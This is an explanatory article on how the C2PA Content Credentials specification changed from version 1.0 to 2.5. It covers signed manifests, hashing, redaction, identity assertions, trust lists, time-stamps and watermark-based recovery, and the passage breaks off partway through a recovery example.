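# The C2PA technical specification: versions 1.0 to 2.5 and what changed

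## Version 1.0 (January 2022): how a signed provenance record works

The C2PA technical specification is an open standard for attaching a signed record of origin and editing history to a digital file. The record's technical name is a C2PA manifest, and its public name is a Content Credential. The photo, video, sound recording or document it describes is called the asset. Software that reads a manifest can be used to check whether the file has changed since signing and whose certificate came with the signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) released version 1.0 in January 2022 and version 2.5 in October 2026. Most of the changes between them are easiest to follow as changes to the 1.0 design.

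### Origins

C2PA grew out of two projects. In 2019, Adobe announced its Content Authenticity Initiative, which works on ways to show the context and history of digital media. Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which dealt with disinformation in online news. PetaPixel's *The First Standard to Assure a Photo’s Authenticity Has Been Created* (2022) reports that the two came together as C2PA in February 2021. Digital Camera World's *This is the world's first industry standard to assure a photo's authenticity* lists Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic among the founders. C2PA's legal home is the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation affiliate for standards groups.

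C2PA released a draft for public comment on 3 September 2021. Adobe's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021) called the open standard "the bedrock for the entire concept". Sources give different dates for the finished text. C2PA's version history, published with version 1.1, dates the "Initial Release" to December 2021. The C2PA press release (2022) is datelined 26 January 2022, although its web page header shows 6 January. Presumably the members settled the text in December and held it for the launch. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Milestones in digital content provenance* describes a public event on 26 January, with guidance documents for implementers alongside the specification.

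Little of the underlying technology was new, and C2PA had set out to invent as little as possible. *C2PA Industry Specification for Content Provenance*, a notice the Coalition for Networked Information circulated on the day of release, pointed to the large existing literature on provenance metadata and chains of trust.

### The parts of a manifest

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera acts as the claim generator, the hardware or software that builds the manifest. It first writes assertions, which C2PA defines as labelled data representing declarations about the asset. One assertion might hold the Exif data, the camera's record of lens, exposure and GPS position. Another holds a thumbnail. The `c2pa.actions` assertion lists what has happened to the image, which so far is a single entry, `c2pa.created`. Companies can add their own kinds of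 assertion under labels that start with their internet domain. Most assertions use CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), a compact binary format for named fields like those JSON stores as text. Exif data stays in a JSON format, and the thumbnail is an image file.

The next part is the claim, which the signature covers. This short CBOR structure names the claim generator, gives the file's media type and an identifier for this version of the asset, and lists every assertion by its address together with a cryptographic hash of its contents. A hash function reduces an input of any length to a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes in the case of SHA-256. Any change to the input gives a different value, and nobody can feasibly construct a second input with the same value. Version 1.0 allows only SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512. C2PA has two texts of version 1.0 online. In the shorter text,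 the hash of an assertion covers only its data, while in the fuller one it also covers the descriptive header, so a manifest built to one rule would fail a check built to the other.

The camera then signs the claim by applying one of seven permitted signature algorithms to the claim's bytes, using a private key. It stores the result in a COSE (CBOR Object Signing and Encryption) structure, an internet standard for packaging signatures. The signature is accompanied by an X.509 certificate, the kind that secure websites use, in which a certificate authority attests that a public key belongs to a named party, the signer. A later edition of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, clarifies that the claim generator signs on behalf of the signer, using the signer's credential.

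All of this goes into JUMBF, the JPEG Universal Metadata Box Format, a scheme of labelled boxes inside other boxes. The outermost box is the manifest store, and for the new photo it looks roughly like this:

```
c2pa                          (manifest store)
  urn:uuid:F9168C5E-...       (manifest)
    c2pa.assertions
      c2pa.actions
      stds.exif
      c2pa.thumbnail.claim.jpeg
      c2pa.hash.data
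    c2pa.claim
    c2pa.signature
```

C2PA considered using CBOR for the whole structure but chose JUMBF because CBOR is not a container format. With CBOR, the coalition would have had to invent a way to mark embedded JSON as JSON, then recreate every other feature that JUMBF already had. A JPEG file holds the manifest store in APP11 segments ahead of the image data, and a PNG file has a chunk for it. GIF and BMP files have no place for it, so their manifests sit in a separate file or on a server.

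### Tying the manifest to the file

The last assertion in that listing, `c2pa.hash.data`, is the hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to the exact bytes of this file. Every standard manifest must have at least one hard binding.

Suppose the finished photo is 2,000,000 bytes long and the manifest takes up 50,000 of them, starting at byte 20. The hash assertion records an exclusion with a start of 20 and a length of 50,000, and it holds the value

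H = SHA-256(bytes 0 to 19, followed by bytes 50,020 to 1,999,999).

The two stretches are 20 and 1,949,980 bytes long, or 1,950,000 in total. A validator, the software that checks manifests, repeats the calculation on the file it receives. If even one bit of byte 1,000,000 has changed, the new value will differ from H, and the validator rejects the manifest with the code `assertion.dataHash.mismatch`. The result doesn't show where the change is or how much it matters. Painting out a person causes a mismatch, but so does saving the JPEG again at slightly lower quality. Correcting a caption in the embedded metadata also causes one if that metadata is in the hashed range, as C2PA recommends.

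The hash has to skip the manifest's own range because H itself lives there. Writing H into the file would change the file, which would change the hash, and so on without end. The signature adds a second difficulty. It comes last, nobody knows its exact size in advance, and in a JPEG a longer manifest pushes the image data further down the file. The procedure in C2PA's text is to reserve the space first:

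1. The claim generator writes a hash assertion with a start and length of zero and some padding, then a temporary claim, then an empty signature with about 25 kilobytes of filler.
2. It embeds the manifest store in the file, after which nothing will move.
3. It goes back and enters 20 and 50,000, trimming the padding so that the box keeps its size.
4. It hashes the completed assertion, writes that hash into the claim and signs the claim.

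If the signature overflows its space, the claim generator starts again with more filler.

Someone could hide extra data in an excluded range, so C2PA calls for a single exclusion where possible. For a JPEG, the validator also compares the excluded length with the total length of the segments that hold the manifest. The contents of the range are protected separately, because the signature covers the claim and the claim's hashes cover the assertions.

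The validator first finds the active manifest, which is the last one in the store. It checks that the certificate is acceptable and that the signature matches the claim. It then hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash recorded in the claim. Finally, it hashes the file's bytes and compares the result with the hash assertion. The manifest is valid only if every step succeeds.

If a forger repaints part of the photo, the new pixels no longer match H. The forger can compute a new H and write it into the hash assertion, but then the assertion no longer matches its entry in the claim (`assertion.hashedURI.mismatch`). Correcting the claim invalidates the signature (`claimSignature.mismatch`), and only the camera's private key can produce a new signature that matches the camera's certificate. A forger without that key can only sign with a different one, which produces an intact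 manifest containing a different certificate.

Whether that manifest passed depended on whose certificates the validator accepted, a choice version 1.0 left largely open. Each validator kept its own list of accepted certificate authorities. C2PA advised developers to let users configure the list, and to supply defaults or offer lists maintained by outside parties, but it named no such list. If a certificate did not trace back to an accepted authority, the validator returned the code `signingCredential.untrusted`. Users could also keep a private "address book" of individual certificates, so that a journalist, for example, could accept material from sources that no public list would include. By default, a signing certificate had to be valid for protecting e-mail, presumably because the certificate industry had no established category for signing media. A manifest without a trusted time-stamp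 became invalid when its certificate expired.

For MP4 and related formats, version 1.0 has a second kind of hard binding, which can hash a video in pieces so that a stream can be validated before the whole file arrives. To limit the size of the manifest, it arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash combines two from the row below, up to a single root. The manifest stores one row of the tree, and each piece of video carries the extra hashes that a validator needs to get from that piece up to the stored row. The implementer chooses which row to store. A higher row makes the manifest smaller but adds more hashes to every piece. With 1,024 pieces and 32-byte hashes, storing only the root takes 32 bytes in the manifest and ten hashes, or 320 bytes, in every piece. Storing the row of 32 hashes takes 1,024 bytes in the manifest and 160 in every piece. Storing the bottom row takes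 32,768 bytes in the manifest and no extra hashes in the pieces.

### Editing the photo

The photographer then opens the picture in an editing program, crops it and exports a 1,500,000-byte file. The camera's hard binding does not match the new file, and the program does not have the camera's key. The program therefore keeps the camera's manifest unchanged and adds a second one, with an actions assertion (`c2pa.cropped`), a hash of the new file and an ingredient assertion.

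An ingredient is an earlier asset that went into the present one. The assertion about it gives the original's title and format, often a thumbnail, and the address and hash of the camera's manifest, which the program copies into the new manifest store. It also records the relationship, here `parentOf` because the cropped picture derives from the original. A logo pasted into the corner would be `componentOf`. A manifest may have many components but at most one parent. The program signs with its own certificate and places its manifest last, which makes it the active one. The fuller text of 1.0 puts the camera's manifest beside the new manifest in the store, while the shorter text puts it inside the new manifest. If the two manifests come to 90,000 bytes, they exceed the 64-kilobyte limit of one JPEG segment and are split across two adjacent ones. The new hash skips those 90,000 bytes and covers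 the other 1,410,000.

A validator that later receives only the cropped file can still verify the camera's signature and compare the camera's assertions with its claim. It cannot check the camera's file hash, because the cropped file no longer contains the 1,950,000 bytes used to compute it. The editing program was the last software able to check that hash, and C2PA recommends that it do so on import and record the result in the ingredient assertion.

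Under version 1.0, a validator may skip the ingredients of a standard manifest, and if it does examine them, it must not try to establish trust in their signers. If the signer of the active manifest is acceptable, the earlier manifests are trusted too, so after ten edits by ten programs, trust in the entire history depends on the tenth signer. If the program that signed the active manifest found a fault in an ingredient, recorded it and signed anyway, the validator accepts the ingredient and must present the recorded fault to anyone who explores the history.

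### Redaction

The photographer may want to remove some information from the camera's manifest, such as GPS coordinates that could reveal a source's home. A program can redact an assertion from an ingredient's manifest by deleting it or overwriting its data with zeros. The camera's signature remains valid because it covers the claim, which contains only a hash of the Exif assertion. The new claim must list the address of the redacted assertion, and the validator then skips the hash check for it. Since the address includes the assertion's label, a reader can see that Exif data is missing, but not what it contained.

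A program can redact only whole assertions. To remove the location but keep the camera model, it redacts the Exif assertion and adds a shortened copy under its own signature. If the image stays the same, the program records the change in an update manifest, which has no hard binding or actions of its own. The validator then uses the hard binding of the manifest being updated.

A claim cannot redact its own assertions. No one may redact actions assertions, which C2PA considers essential for understanding an asset's history, and a validator rejects any claim that lists one for redaction. The redaction rule in versions 1.0 and 1.1 protects only actions assertions, while later versions also protect the hard binding. The validation steps in 1.0 do, however, reject a standard manifest that has no hard binding.

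### An intact record and a true one

If the cropped photo passes every check, C2PA allows a validator to state the following "and no more": the active manifest has not changed since signing, the bytes under the hard binding have not changed since the claim generator produced the manifest, and the party named in the certificate signed the claim. The assertions are "statements by the signer and their contents are not verified". If the signer declares that a picture of Porto on Monday shows Lisbon on Tuesday, every hash still matches. This was deliberate, because C2PA's guiding principles bar the specification from judging whether provenance data is good or bad.

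The signer named in a certificate may be a device or an online service rather than a person, and the name may be a pseudonym. Version 1.0 also supports credentials that identify people and organisations, a feature that Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol highlighted in a launch-day message, which Prorock (2022) quoted on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. A validator checks only that such a credential has not been altered since signing. It does not check the proofs inside the credential.

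A camera aimed at a high-quality print or screen makes a real capture of a false scene and signs it correctly. Version 1.0 addresses this case with an optional assertion for a depth map, a three-dimensional measurement of the scene. The camera must capture the depth map optically; a program may not infer it from a flat image. The specification also has a code for reporting that the depth map and the picture disagree, with a "picture-of-picture attack" as the example. A flat depth map for what looks like a street is good evidence of a fake, but ordinary validation does not include this check, so a person or another program has to draw that conclusion.

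A missing manifest proves very little, because use of the standard is voluntary and manifests are easy to remove. Anyone can delete the APP11 segments from a JPEG, and the picture will still open normally and fail no check, since there is no manifest to validate. Version 1.0 allowed for soft bindings, which are fingerprints or watermarks that can be used to find a separated manifest, but its list of approved soft binding algorithms was empty.

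## Versions 1.1 to 2.0 (2022 to January 2024): people's identities removed from the core specification

C2PA published four 1.x revisions between September 2022 and November 2023, then version 2.0 in January 2024. The 1.x revisions mostly fixed weaknesses in hashing and added support for more file types. Version 2.0 removed the identities of people and organisations from the core specification, and a separate group has since written the standard that people and organisations use to sign.

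### Hashing, editing records and file types in 1.1 to 1.4

Version 1.1 (September 2022) let claim generators add a salt, which is random data hashed together with an assertion's content. The salt makes redacted content harder to guess. When a program deletes an assertion, the assertion's hash stays in the claim, so without a salt, anyone who can guess the deleted content can check the guess by hashing it. If the assertion held only the name of one of a newsroom's 200 photographers, finding the name would take at most 200 attempts. C2PA's salt is 16 or 32 random bytes in the assertion's descriptive header, so the guesser would have to try each name with at least 2^128 possible salts. This protection fails if the salt remains after redaction. Deleting the whole assertion removes the salt, but overwriting only the data with zeros may leave it behind.

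Version 1.1 also replaced the hard binding for MP4 and related formats. These files consist of boxes, each with a length and a four-letter type. In a typical video, the `moov` box holds an index and the `mdat` box holds the pictures and sound. The first version of the hash, `c2pa.hash.bmff`, covered the contents of every box not on an exclusion list, but did not cover the boxes' positions in the file. This was a weakness because the index can locate data by its distance from the start of the file.

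The second version, `c2pa.hash.bmff.v2`, puts each top-level box's position in the file, as an eight-byte number, in front of the box's contents before hashing. Suppose the index points the player to byte 60,008 for the first frame, just inside an `mdat` box that starts at byte 60,000. A forger could add a million bytes to an earlier box that is excluded from the hash, which pushes the real pictures back, and place other footage at byte 60,008. Under the first version, the hash would still match because the contents of the index and the `mdat` box are unchanged, but the player would show the forger's footage. Under the second, the position hashed with `mdat` would change from 60,000 to 1,060,000, so the hash would change too. C2PA mentions only "a potential security risk" in the first version, so this attack is an illustration of what the added number prevents.

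C2PA also shortened the list of boxes that every such hash had to exclude, because it had found some of the exclusions insecure. Specification 1.3 barred claim generators from writing the first version of the hash and let validators treat files that relied on it as having no manifest. Specification 2.0 removed that first version, and specification 2.1 added a third version of the hash.

Version 1.2 (October 2022) added a `digitalSourceType` field to the actions assertion to record how content was made. Its values come mainly from a vocabulary of the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry. The value `digitalCapture` means a device such as a camera captured the content, and `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means a trained AI model generated it. Like other assertions, the field is an unverified declaration, so an image can be marked `digitalCapture` even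 if no device captured it.

Version 1.3 (April 2023) introduced a hard binding that doesn't use byte positions. The claim generator lists a JPEG's segments or a PNG's chunks by name, with a hash for each one or for each group of adjacent ones. A group's hash also covers any bytes between them. If a JPEG contains an APP11 segment that is neither part of the manifest store nor in the list, the validator rejects the manifest with the code `assertion.boxesHash.unknownBox`. C2PA recommended this method in 1.3 and strongly recommended it in 2.0 for every format that supports it.

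The same version made records of editing more precise by letting an assertion refer to a region of the asset, in space, time or both. C2PA's example is an animated logo that fills a rectangle 200 pixels wide and 112 high for the first 5.2 seconds of a video. Ingredient assertions could also include embedded data. The version added support for GIF, WebP, AVI and AIFF files. Under version 1.0, manifests for GIFs had to be stored outside the file.

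Version 1.4 (November 2023) extended embedding to fonts and ZIP-based document formats, including EPUB books and Microsoft Office files. The claim generator hashes each file in the archive in its compressed or encrypted form, so a validator doesn't need the decryption key. It then hashes the archive's central directory, the list at the end that software uses to find the files. Otherwise, someone could add a file to a document without changing any existing hash.

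The manifest is a file in the ZIP archive, so the claim generator first writes a placeholder of zeros, hashes the directory, then overwrites the placeholder with the finished manifest. ZIP directories normally record a checksum for every file, but C2PA requires the manifest's checksum to be zero, presumably so that overwriting the placeholder leaves the directory unchanged. Version 1.4 also allows compressed manifests. The hash of a compressed manifest covers the compressed bytes, so a validator can check the manifest before unpacking it.

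### People in the 1.x versions

In the 1.x versions, an "actor" could be a person, an organisation, a device or a program. C2PA defined the signer as an actor, "human or non-human", so a photographer could hold the certificate and sign personally. A program could also sign and name the photographer in an assertion, for example as the work's author or as the person who made a particular edit.

The name could come with a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Verifiable Credential, a file in which an issuer signs statements about a subject. C2PA's example is a credential from the National Press Photographers Association stating that John Doe is a member. The claim generator could store a copy in the manifest, so a validator didn't have to request information about him from a server and thereby reveal to outsiders what it was checking.

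In this arrangement John Doe never signed anything about the photo. His credential showed, at most, that the association vouched for him. C2PA acknowledged that such credentials were "not a mechanism for verifying that a particular actor authorised a claim", and they did not affect whether a validator trusted the manifest. A dishonest signer could copy Doe's credential from one manifest and attach it to a picture Doe had never seen. A later signer who noticed could add a review of the assertion, with a score from 1 to 5 and a code for misattribution. In C2PA's sample review, the reviewer states that the editor was Aswhini Viswanathan, not Stacey Higgs, which would leave a reader with statements from two signers and no signature from either editor.

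Version 1.1 added endorsements to cover companies that handle an asset after publication. For example, a broadcaster could sign a statement allowing a delivery company, identified by its signing credential, to publish, transcode or repackage the broadcaster's video during a set period. The delivery company placed the statement in its own manifest, where a validator could find it.

### What version 2.0 removed

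C2PA's version history describes 2.0 as "a significant departure from previous versions". Actors could now "only be hardware or software entities". C2PA called this a "philosophical change" and gave no reason for it there, only a list of its effects:

- Signers may use only X.509 certificates. This changed little in practice, since 1.3 had left room for other kinds of signing credential without defining any.
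- The section on Verifiable Credentials is gone, as are the `actors` field, in which an edit could name the person who made it, and the option to identify a person as the source of an assertion.
- The endorsement assertion is gone.
- So is the training and data-mining assertion, with which a signer could state whether others might use the asset for purposes such as training AI models.

The introduction changed too. In 1.3, provenance allowed creators to disclose "who created or changed an asset". The corresponding sentence in 2.0 covers how the asset came about, what changed and how, but not who was responsible. The design goal on privacy no longer includes the word "identity", and the example of information that a person might contribute changed from copyright to alternative text for accessibility. However, the 2.0 glossary still defines an actor as "human or non-human" and includes the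 person using a camera or an editing program.

C2PA also replaced the separate assertions for Exif, press and Schema.org metadata with a single `c2pa.metadata` assertion, which accepts only a fixed set of schemas and values. The Schema.org assertion had been one of the places to record an author's name. Outside groups could still define their own assertions, which is how personal identity later returned.

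### Created and gathered assertions

Under 1.x, every assertion in the active manifest counted as the signer's own statement, although an optional field could record that the information came from elsewhere, such as a phone's operating system, a remote server or a person who wanted to stay anonymous. Version 2.0 made a similar distinction in the claim itself by splitting its list of assertions in two.

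The `created_assertions` list holds what the claim generator made itself, and it must include the hard binding. The optional `gathered_assertions` list holds what other components in the workflow supplied. For example, an editing program might crop a photo and receive a description of the scene from a newsroom's picture database. The record of the crop and the hash of the new file are created assertions, and the description is a gathered one. The program's signature covers both lists, so any later change to the description can be detected. The program asserts the crop and the hash itself, but for the description it asserts only that it collected this text when it built the claim. A validator does not verify the contents of either list.

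Version 2.0 also narrowed the signer's responsibility for ordinary metadata. C2PA had advised claim generators to include a file's embedded captions and camera data in the hash. Under 2.0, a signer may decline to sign this metadata. The hash must then exclude it, so anyone can change a caption without breaking the hard binding. C2PA considers such exclusions a security concern in byte-range hashing, which is one reason it prefers hashing by named segments.

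In version 2.0, each claim has exactly one claim generator, which must also be the signer. A validator using 1.3 could report that an actor named in the certificate had signed the claim, while one using 2.0 reports which claim generator produced it. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation organisation, accordingly describe the certificate as "evidence of the tool used".

### The first C2PA Trust List

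Under 1.x, validators chose their own certificate authorities. Version 2.0 introduced the C2PA Trust List, which contains authorities that C2PA provides. Because only hardware and software remained as actors, this was in effect a list of authorities for certifying products. A validator must maintain this list, a list of any additional authorities, and a list of the certificate purposes it accepts.

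C2PA noted that some of these lists could be empty in the first design, and it still advised developers to let users add authorities. It also kept the private address book of individual certificates, so two validators could still disagree about the same file. The rules did not require a certificate made for signing media. The e-mail default from 1.0 remained, with document signing as an alternative since 1.3. C2PA only later made product certification a condition for entry to the list.

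Version 2.0 also named two results that earlier versions had not distinguished. A manifest is "well-formed" if its structure, hashes and signature pass the checks, and "valid" if the validator also trusts the signer's certificate. If a hobbyist signs a manifest with a home-made certificate, it can be well-formed, but it is valid only for someone who has chosen to trust that certificate.

### The identity assertion

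The Creator Assertions Working Group took on identifying people. At a meeting on 26 February 2024, members agreed to finish a version for X.509 certificates first so that some business partners could proceed quickly (Creator Assertions Working Group, 2024). Verifiable Credentials would follow because they needed more time and discussion. The group approved its version 1.0 on 9 September 2024.

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines an assertion labelled `cawg.identity`, which a claim generator places in an ordinary manifest. For a photographer, Alice, it might look like this:

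```
cawg.identity
  signer_payload
    referenced_assertions   c2pa.hash.data, with its hash
                            c2pa.actions, with its hash
    sig_type                cawg.x509.cose
    role                    cawg.creator
  signature                 (Alice's)
  pad1, pad2                (filler)
```

Alice signs the `signer_payload`, which lists the assertions she stands behind. The editing program reserves space for her signature, as it does for its own:

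1. The program creates the other assertions and a placeholder for Alice's.
2. It lays out the file and calculates the hard binding.
3. It sends the list of assertions and hashes to Alice's signing software, which signs the list with her key.
4. It puts the finished identity assertion in place of the placeholder, builds the claim and signs it.

The manifest then contains two signatures. Alice's covers the assertions on her list, and the program's covers everything, including her identity assertion.

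Her list must include the hard binding, which ties her signature to one file. If a forger copies her identity assertion into another picture's manifest, the validator checks the new claim for the assertions on her list and doesn't find the original hash (`cawg.identity.assertion.mismatch`). If the forger copies the hash assertion as well, the hash doesn't match the new picture's bytes.

A forger could still build a new manifest around the same picture, keep everything Alice signed and add a false description. Her signature would remain intact but would not cover the description, so a viewer that displayed her name over the whole record would mislead its users. As an optional defence, version 1.0 let Alice also sign a hash of the entire expected claim (calculated with zeros in place of the hash of her own unfinished assertion), a hash of the program's certificate, or a description of the other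 people she expected to sign. According to DIF (2026), version 1.3 dropped the field for other signers "and similar fields", presumably including those for the two hashes, and no known software had used them.

The working group interprets a signature as authorisation of the asset or active participation in producing it, not as a claim of ownership. The suggested roles include creator, editor, producer, publisher and sponsor, and several people can sign in one manifest. A news agency can endorse Alice's credential by putting her identity assertion on its own list. A validator must find the manifest well-formed, though not necessarily valid, before reporting on any of these signatures. The validator can therefore check Alice's signature even if it doesn't trust the certificate of the program she used.

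Version 1.0 of the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* was designed around X.509 certificates. A draft of version 1.1 (October 2024) added a second method, identity claims aggregation. An aggregator collects statements about a person from identity providers and puts them into identity assertions on that person's behalf. DIF's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* explains that an aggregator also witnesses proofs that someone controls identifiers held elsewhere. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* recommends certificates for large organisations, such as publishers, and aggregators for individuals.

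When an aggregator signs the photo instead of Alice, the signature's value depends on how carefully the aggregator checked her identity. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that a valid signature proves only that the signer controls the aggregator's identifier. Anyone can create certain kinds of identifier, so an attacker could set up an aggregator and assert any identity. The initiative's software library therefore trusts only aggregators on an explicit list.

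The group kept its name when it joined the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) in March 2025, in a collaboration with the Trust Over IP Foundation. It approved version 1.3, the current version, in summer 2026. Its specifications now also include the training and data-mining assertion that C2PA dropped. Whom to trust is less settled for people than for products, which C2PA covers with its Trust List. An earlier DIF newsletter described the group as still exploring a trust anchor for identity assertions. In August 2026, the group was working out how software should query registries of trusted issuers and a long-term plan for governing who issues identity credentials.

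### Privacy

The main reply to worries about surveillance is that a manifest doesn't need an identity assertion. C2PA's position is that creators and publishers "always have control over whether provenance data is included". Someone who has included a name can also have it redacted. This is simpler than under 1.x, when a program had to erase the Verifiable Credential and then redact every assertion that referred to it, or validation would fail.

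The Creator Assertions Working Group gives the example of Jane, a human rights defender who films violence at a protest. Her camera is linked to a digital wallet and records her identity in every file. She sends the footage to a human rights organisation, which checks it, decides that publishing her name could endanger her, and redacts the identity assertion before release.

By default, Jane's name is in the footage until the organisation removes it, so anyone who seizes the camera or intercepts the file can read it. Even after redaction, the label `cawg.identity` remains in the list of removed assertions, so viewers can tell that somebody signed. Jane would be safer if she left the wallet unlinked while filming.

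A signed file without an identity assertion is not necessarily anonymous. If a manufacturer gives each camera its own certificate, the same certificate appears on every signed picture from that camera. Anyone who can link one of those pictures to the camera's owner can then link the rest.

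## Versions 2.1 and 2.2 (September 2024 and May 2025): stricter validation, and recovery by watermark or fingerprint

Version 2.1, dated 20 September 2024, changed what a validator must check and how it reports the result. Version 2.2, which Rosenthol (2025) announced on 5 May 2025, clarified parts of 2.1 and added a standard way to recover a manifest separated from its file.

### Well-formed, valid and trusted

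In 2.0, a manifest could be well-formed or valid. In 2.1, C2PA defined three states for manifests and one for assets:

- A manifest is well-formed if it follows the specification's rules, contains only the assertions that its type allows, and has assertions and ingredients that meet their own requirements.
- It is valid if it is also unchanged since signing, the signature matches, the signature falls within the certificate's dates, and nobody has revoked the certificate.
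- It is trusted if it is valid and the validator accepts the signer's certificate.
- An asset is valid if the bytes under its hard binding are unchanged and its active manifest is valid or trusted.

The word "valid" therefore no longer implies that the validator trusts the certificate. Under 2.1, the hobbyist's manifest with the home-made certificate is valid but not trusted, and the hobbyist's photo is a valid asset. Somebody else's photo is also a valid asset if the hobbyist has signed it again under a false description. A program that displayed only "valid" would not show whether anyone vouches for the signer.

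Since version 2.1, a validator has had to check ingredients, which version 1.0 let it skip. A manifest cannot be well-formed if its ingredients break the rules. For the cropped photo in the earlier example, the validator now has to examine the camera's manifest as well as the editing program's. It can still test only the active manifest's hard binding.

Stricter checks on ingredients could have made redaction impossible, because the two older forms of the ingredient assertion identify an earlier manifest by a hash of the whole manifest. That hash changes when someone redacts data such as GPS coordinates. Version 2.1 added a third form, which also includes a hash of the earlier manifest's signature. Redaction doesn't alter the signature, so the validator can check that hash instead. C2PA warns in version 2.2 that validation fails if someone redacts a manifest cited in either older form.

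C2PA stated that 2.1 addressed all "publicly disclosed security vulnerabilities", but it didn't name them. The list of changes gives some idea of where the weak points may have been, though some changes may be routine corrections. Validators now have to check the hashes of data boxes, which hold arbitrary data, and of custom boxes. They have procedures for handling two manifests with the same identifier and "orphaned" manifests, which no other manifest in the store refers to. C2PA also revised the hashing of MP4-type files, ZIP archives and formats such as JPEG.

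### Trusted time-stamps

The "valid" state depends on when the signer signed. Suppose a camera's certificate runs from 1 March 2025 to 1 March 2026, the camera signs a photo on 10 January 2026, and a reader checks it in December 2026. The validator has to establish that the camera signed the photo before the certificate expired. The camera's own clock can't prove this, since anyone who controls the camera can change the clock.

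With a trusted time-stamp of 10 January, the signature falls within the certificate's dates, and the manifest can still be valid in December 2026 or decades later. Without one, a validator in December 2026 can only use the current date, which is nine months after the certificate expired. Under a rule C2PA has kept since version 1.0, the camera's manifest can still be well-formed but not valid or trusted, and the photo is no longer a valid asset, even though nobody has altered it.

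To obtain a time-stamp, the claim generator sends a hash, not the photo itself, to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the date. In earlier versions, the hash covered the claim, so the time-stamp proved that the claim existed on that date but not that anyone had signed it by then. Since 2.1, new time-stamps cover the finished signature.

Version 2.1 also introduced the C2PA TSA Trust List, which validators use to identify trusted time-stamping authorities (TSAs), and required validators to keep it separate from their lists for signers. A time-stamping certificate may not serve any other purpose, and a user's private list of signers doesn't apply to time-stamps. Without these restrictions, a signer could vouch for the dates of its own signatures. Users can add other TSAs, just as they can add certificate authorities for signers.

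A camera often has no internet connection when it signs, so it can't request a time-stamp then. Version 2.1 addressed this with the time-stamp manifest, an extra manifest that a time-stamping authority signs later to cover the original signature. Version 2.2 replaced it with a time-stamp assertion in an ordinary update manifest. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, the typical user of this assertion is a claim generator whose predecessor was offline. If the photographer gets a connection on 12 January, a time-stamp from that day is good enough. One from April 2026 would be too late, because the certificate would have expired by then and the time-stamp would only prove that the signature existed by April.

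C2PA normally asks validators to keep reading features that it has retired, but in version 2.3 it tells them not to read time-stamp manifests. A photo with no other time-stamp would presumably stop being valid once its certificate expired. Version 2.3 also gave time-stamps a second use. Each entry in a trust list can have start and end dates, which the validator compares with the time-stamp, or with the current date if there isn't one.

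If a claim generator has no access to a trusted time source, version 2.2 lets it record a "claimed" time of signing. Software may show this time to users, but validators do not use it to decide whether the certificate was valid.

### How files lose their manifests

All of these checks require a manifest, and social media platforms often remove it. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested automatic AI labelling on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Some tools produced only one of the two, so the test used 17 files. Fifteen carried machine-readable signs of AI origin, such as C2PA manifests, other metadata or invisible watermarks. The researchers uploaded the files from empty accounts and checked for labels after 24 hours.

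| Platform | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| YouTube (videos only) | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Total | 59 | 36 (61%) |

TikTok names C2PA metadata as one of its detection methods, but it labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI, whose tools embed C2PA manifests. An earlier test in 2026 by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found lower labelling rates of roughly 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok and 14% on Instagram. That test used only files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the difference may reflect the choice of files as well as any improvement by the platforms.

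A platform can read a manifest, apply a label and then discard the manifest, so the researchers downloaded their uploads where they could and inspected them again. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals. The signals that survived were those Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect, including Google's invisible watermark, SynthID. TikTok consistently added C2PA data recording its own AI label, and some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. The test included no camera photos, but a platform that strips manifests from AI images probably does the same to photographs.

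### Soft bindings from 1.x to 2.3

C2PA allows a claim generator to keep the manifest on a server and write the manifest's web address into the file's metadata, but a platform that removes the manifest is likely to remove the address too. A soft binding instead identifies the picture by its content. It can be an invisible watermark, which a program adds by slightly changing the pixels, or a fingerprint, which a program calculates from the picture without changing it.

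The 1.x versions already had an assertion for recording a soft binding, although C2PA's list of approved algorithms was empty at first. Version 2.0 added an action, `c2pa.watermarked`, to record the insertion of a watermark. Soft bindings must use an algorithm on the approved list, and developers can apply to have theirs added. The list also gives each algorithm a common name so that browsers and repositories can identify it.

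The repository is a searchable collection of manifests. With version 2.1, C2PA published a "proposed API" for searching such a repository, a set of standard requests that programs can send over the web. Version 2.2 made this Soft Binding Resolution API a supplementary specification. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents a version for the TrustMark watermark, in which a program extracts the watermark's identifier and then looks up the matching manifests. Version 2.3 added validation procedures for soft bindings and more specific actions for recording watermarks.

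C2PA calls a Content Credential durable if a soft binding (a watermark or fingerprint) can be used to find it in a repository. Recovery therefore fails if the repository closes or deletes the manifest, even if the watermark is still readable.

### Recovering one photo

Suppose the photographer adds a watermark to the cropped photo from the earlier example. The editing program has to do this before it calculates the hard binding, because the watermark changes the pixels. It then signs the manifest, stores a copy in a repository and exports the 1,500,000-byte file. A social media platform removes the manifests and compresses the photo to 400,000 bytes. A reader's browser could recover the record as follows:

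1. The browser detects the watermark and decodes its identifier.
2. It sends the identifier and the name of the watermark algorithm to the repository (`/matches/byBinding`).
3. The repository returns the identifiers of any matching manifests, up to ten by default.
4. The browser requests one of them (`/manifests/` followed by its identifier) and receives the manifest store.
5. It checks the signature, the certificate and the assertions, all of which pass.
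6. It hashes the 400,000-byte file and compares the result with the hard binding, which doesn't match.

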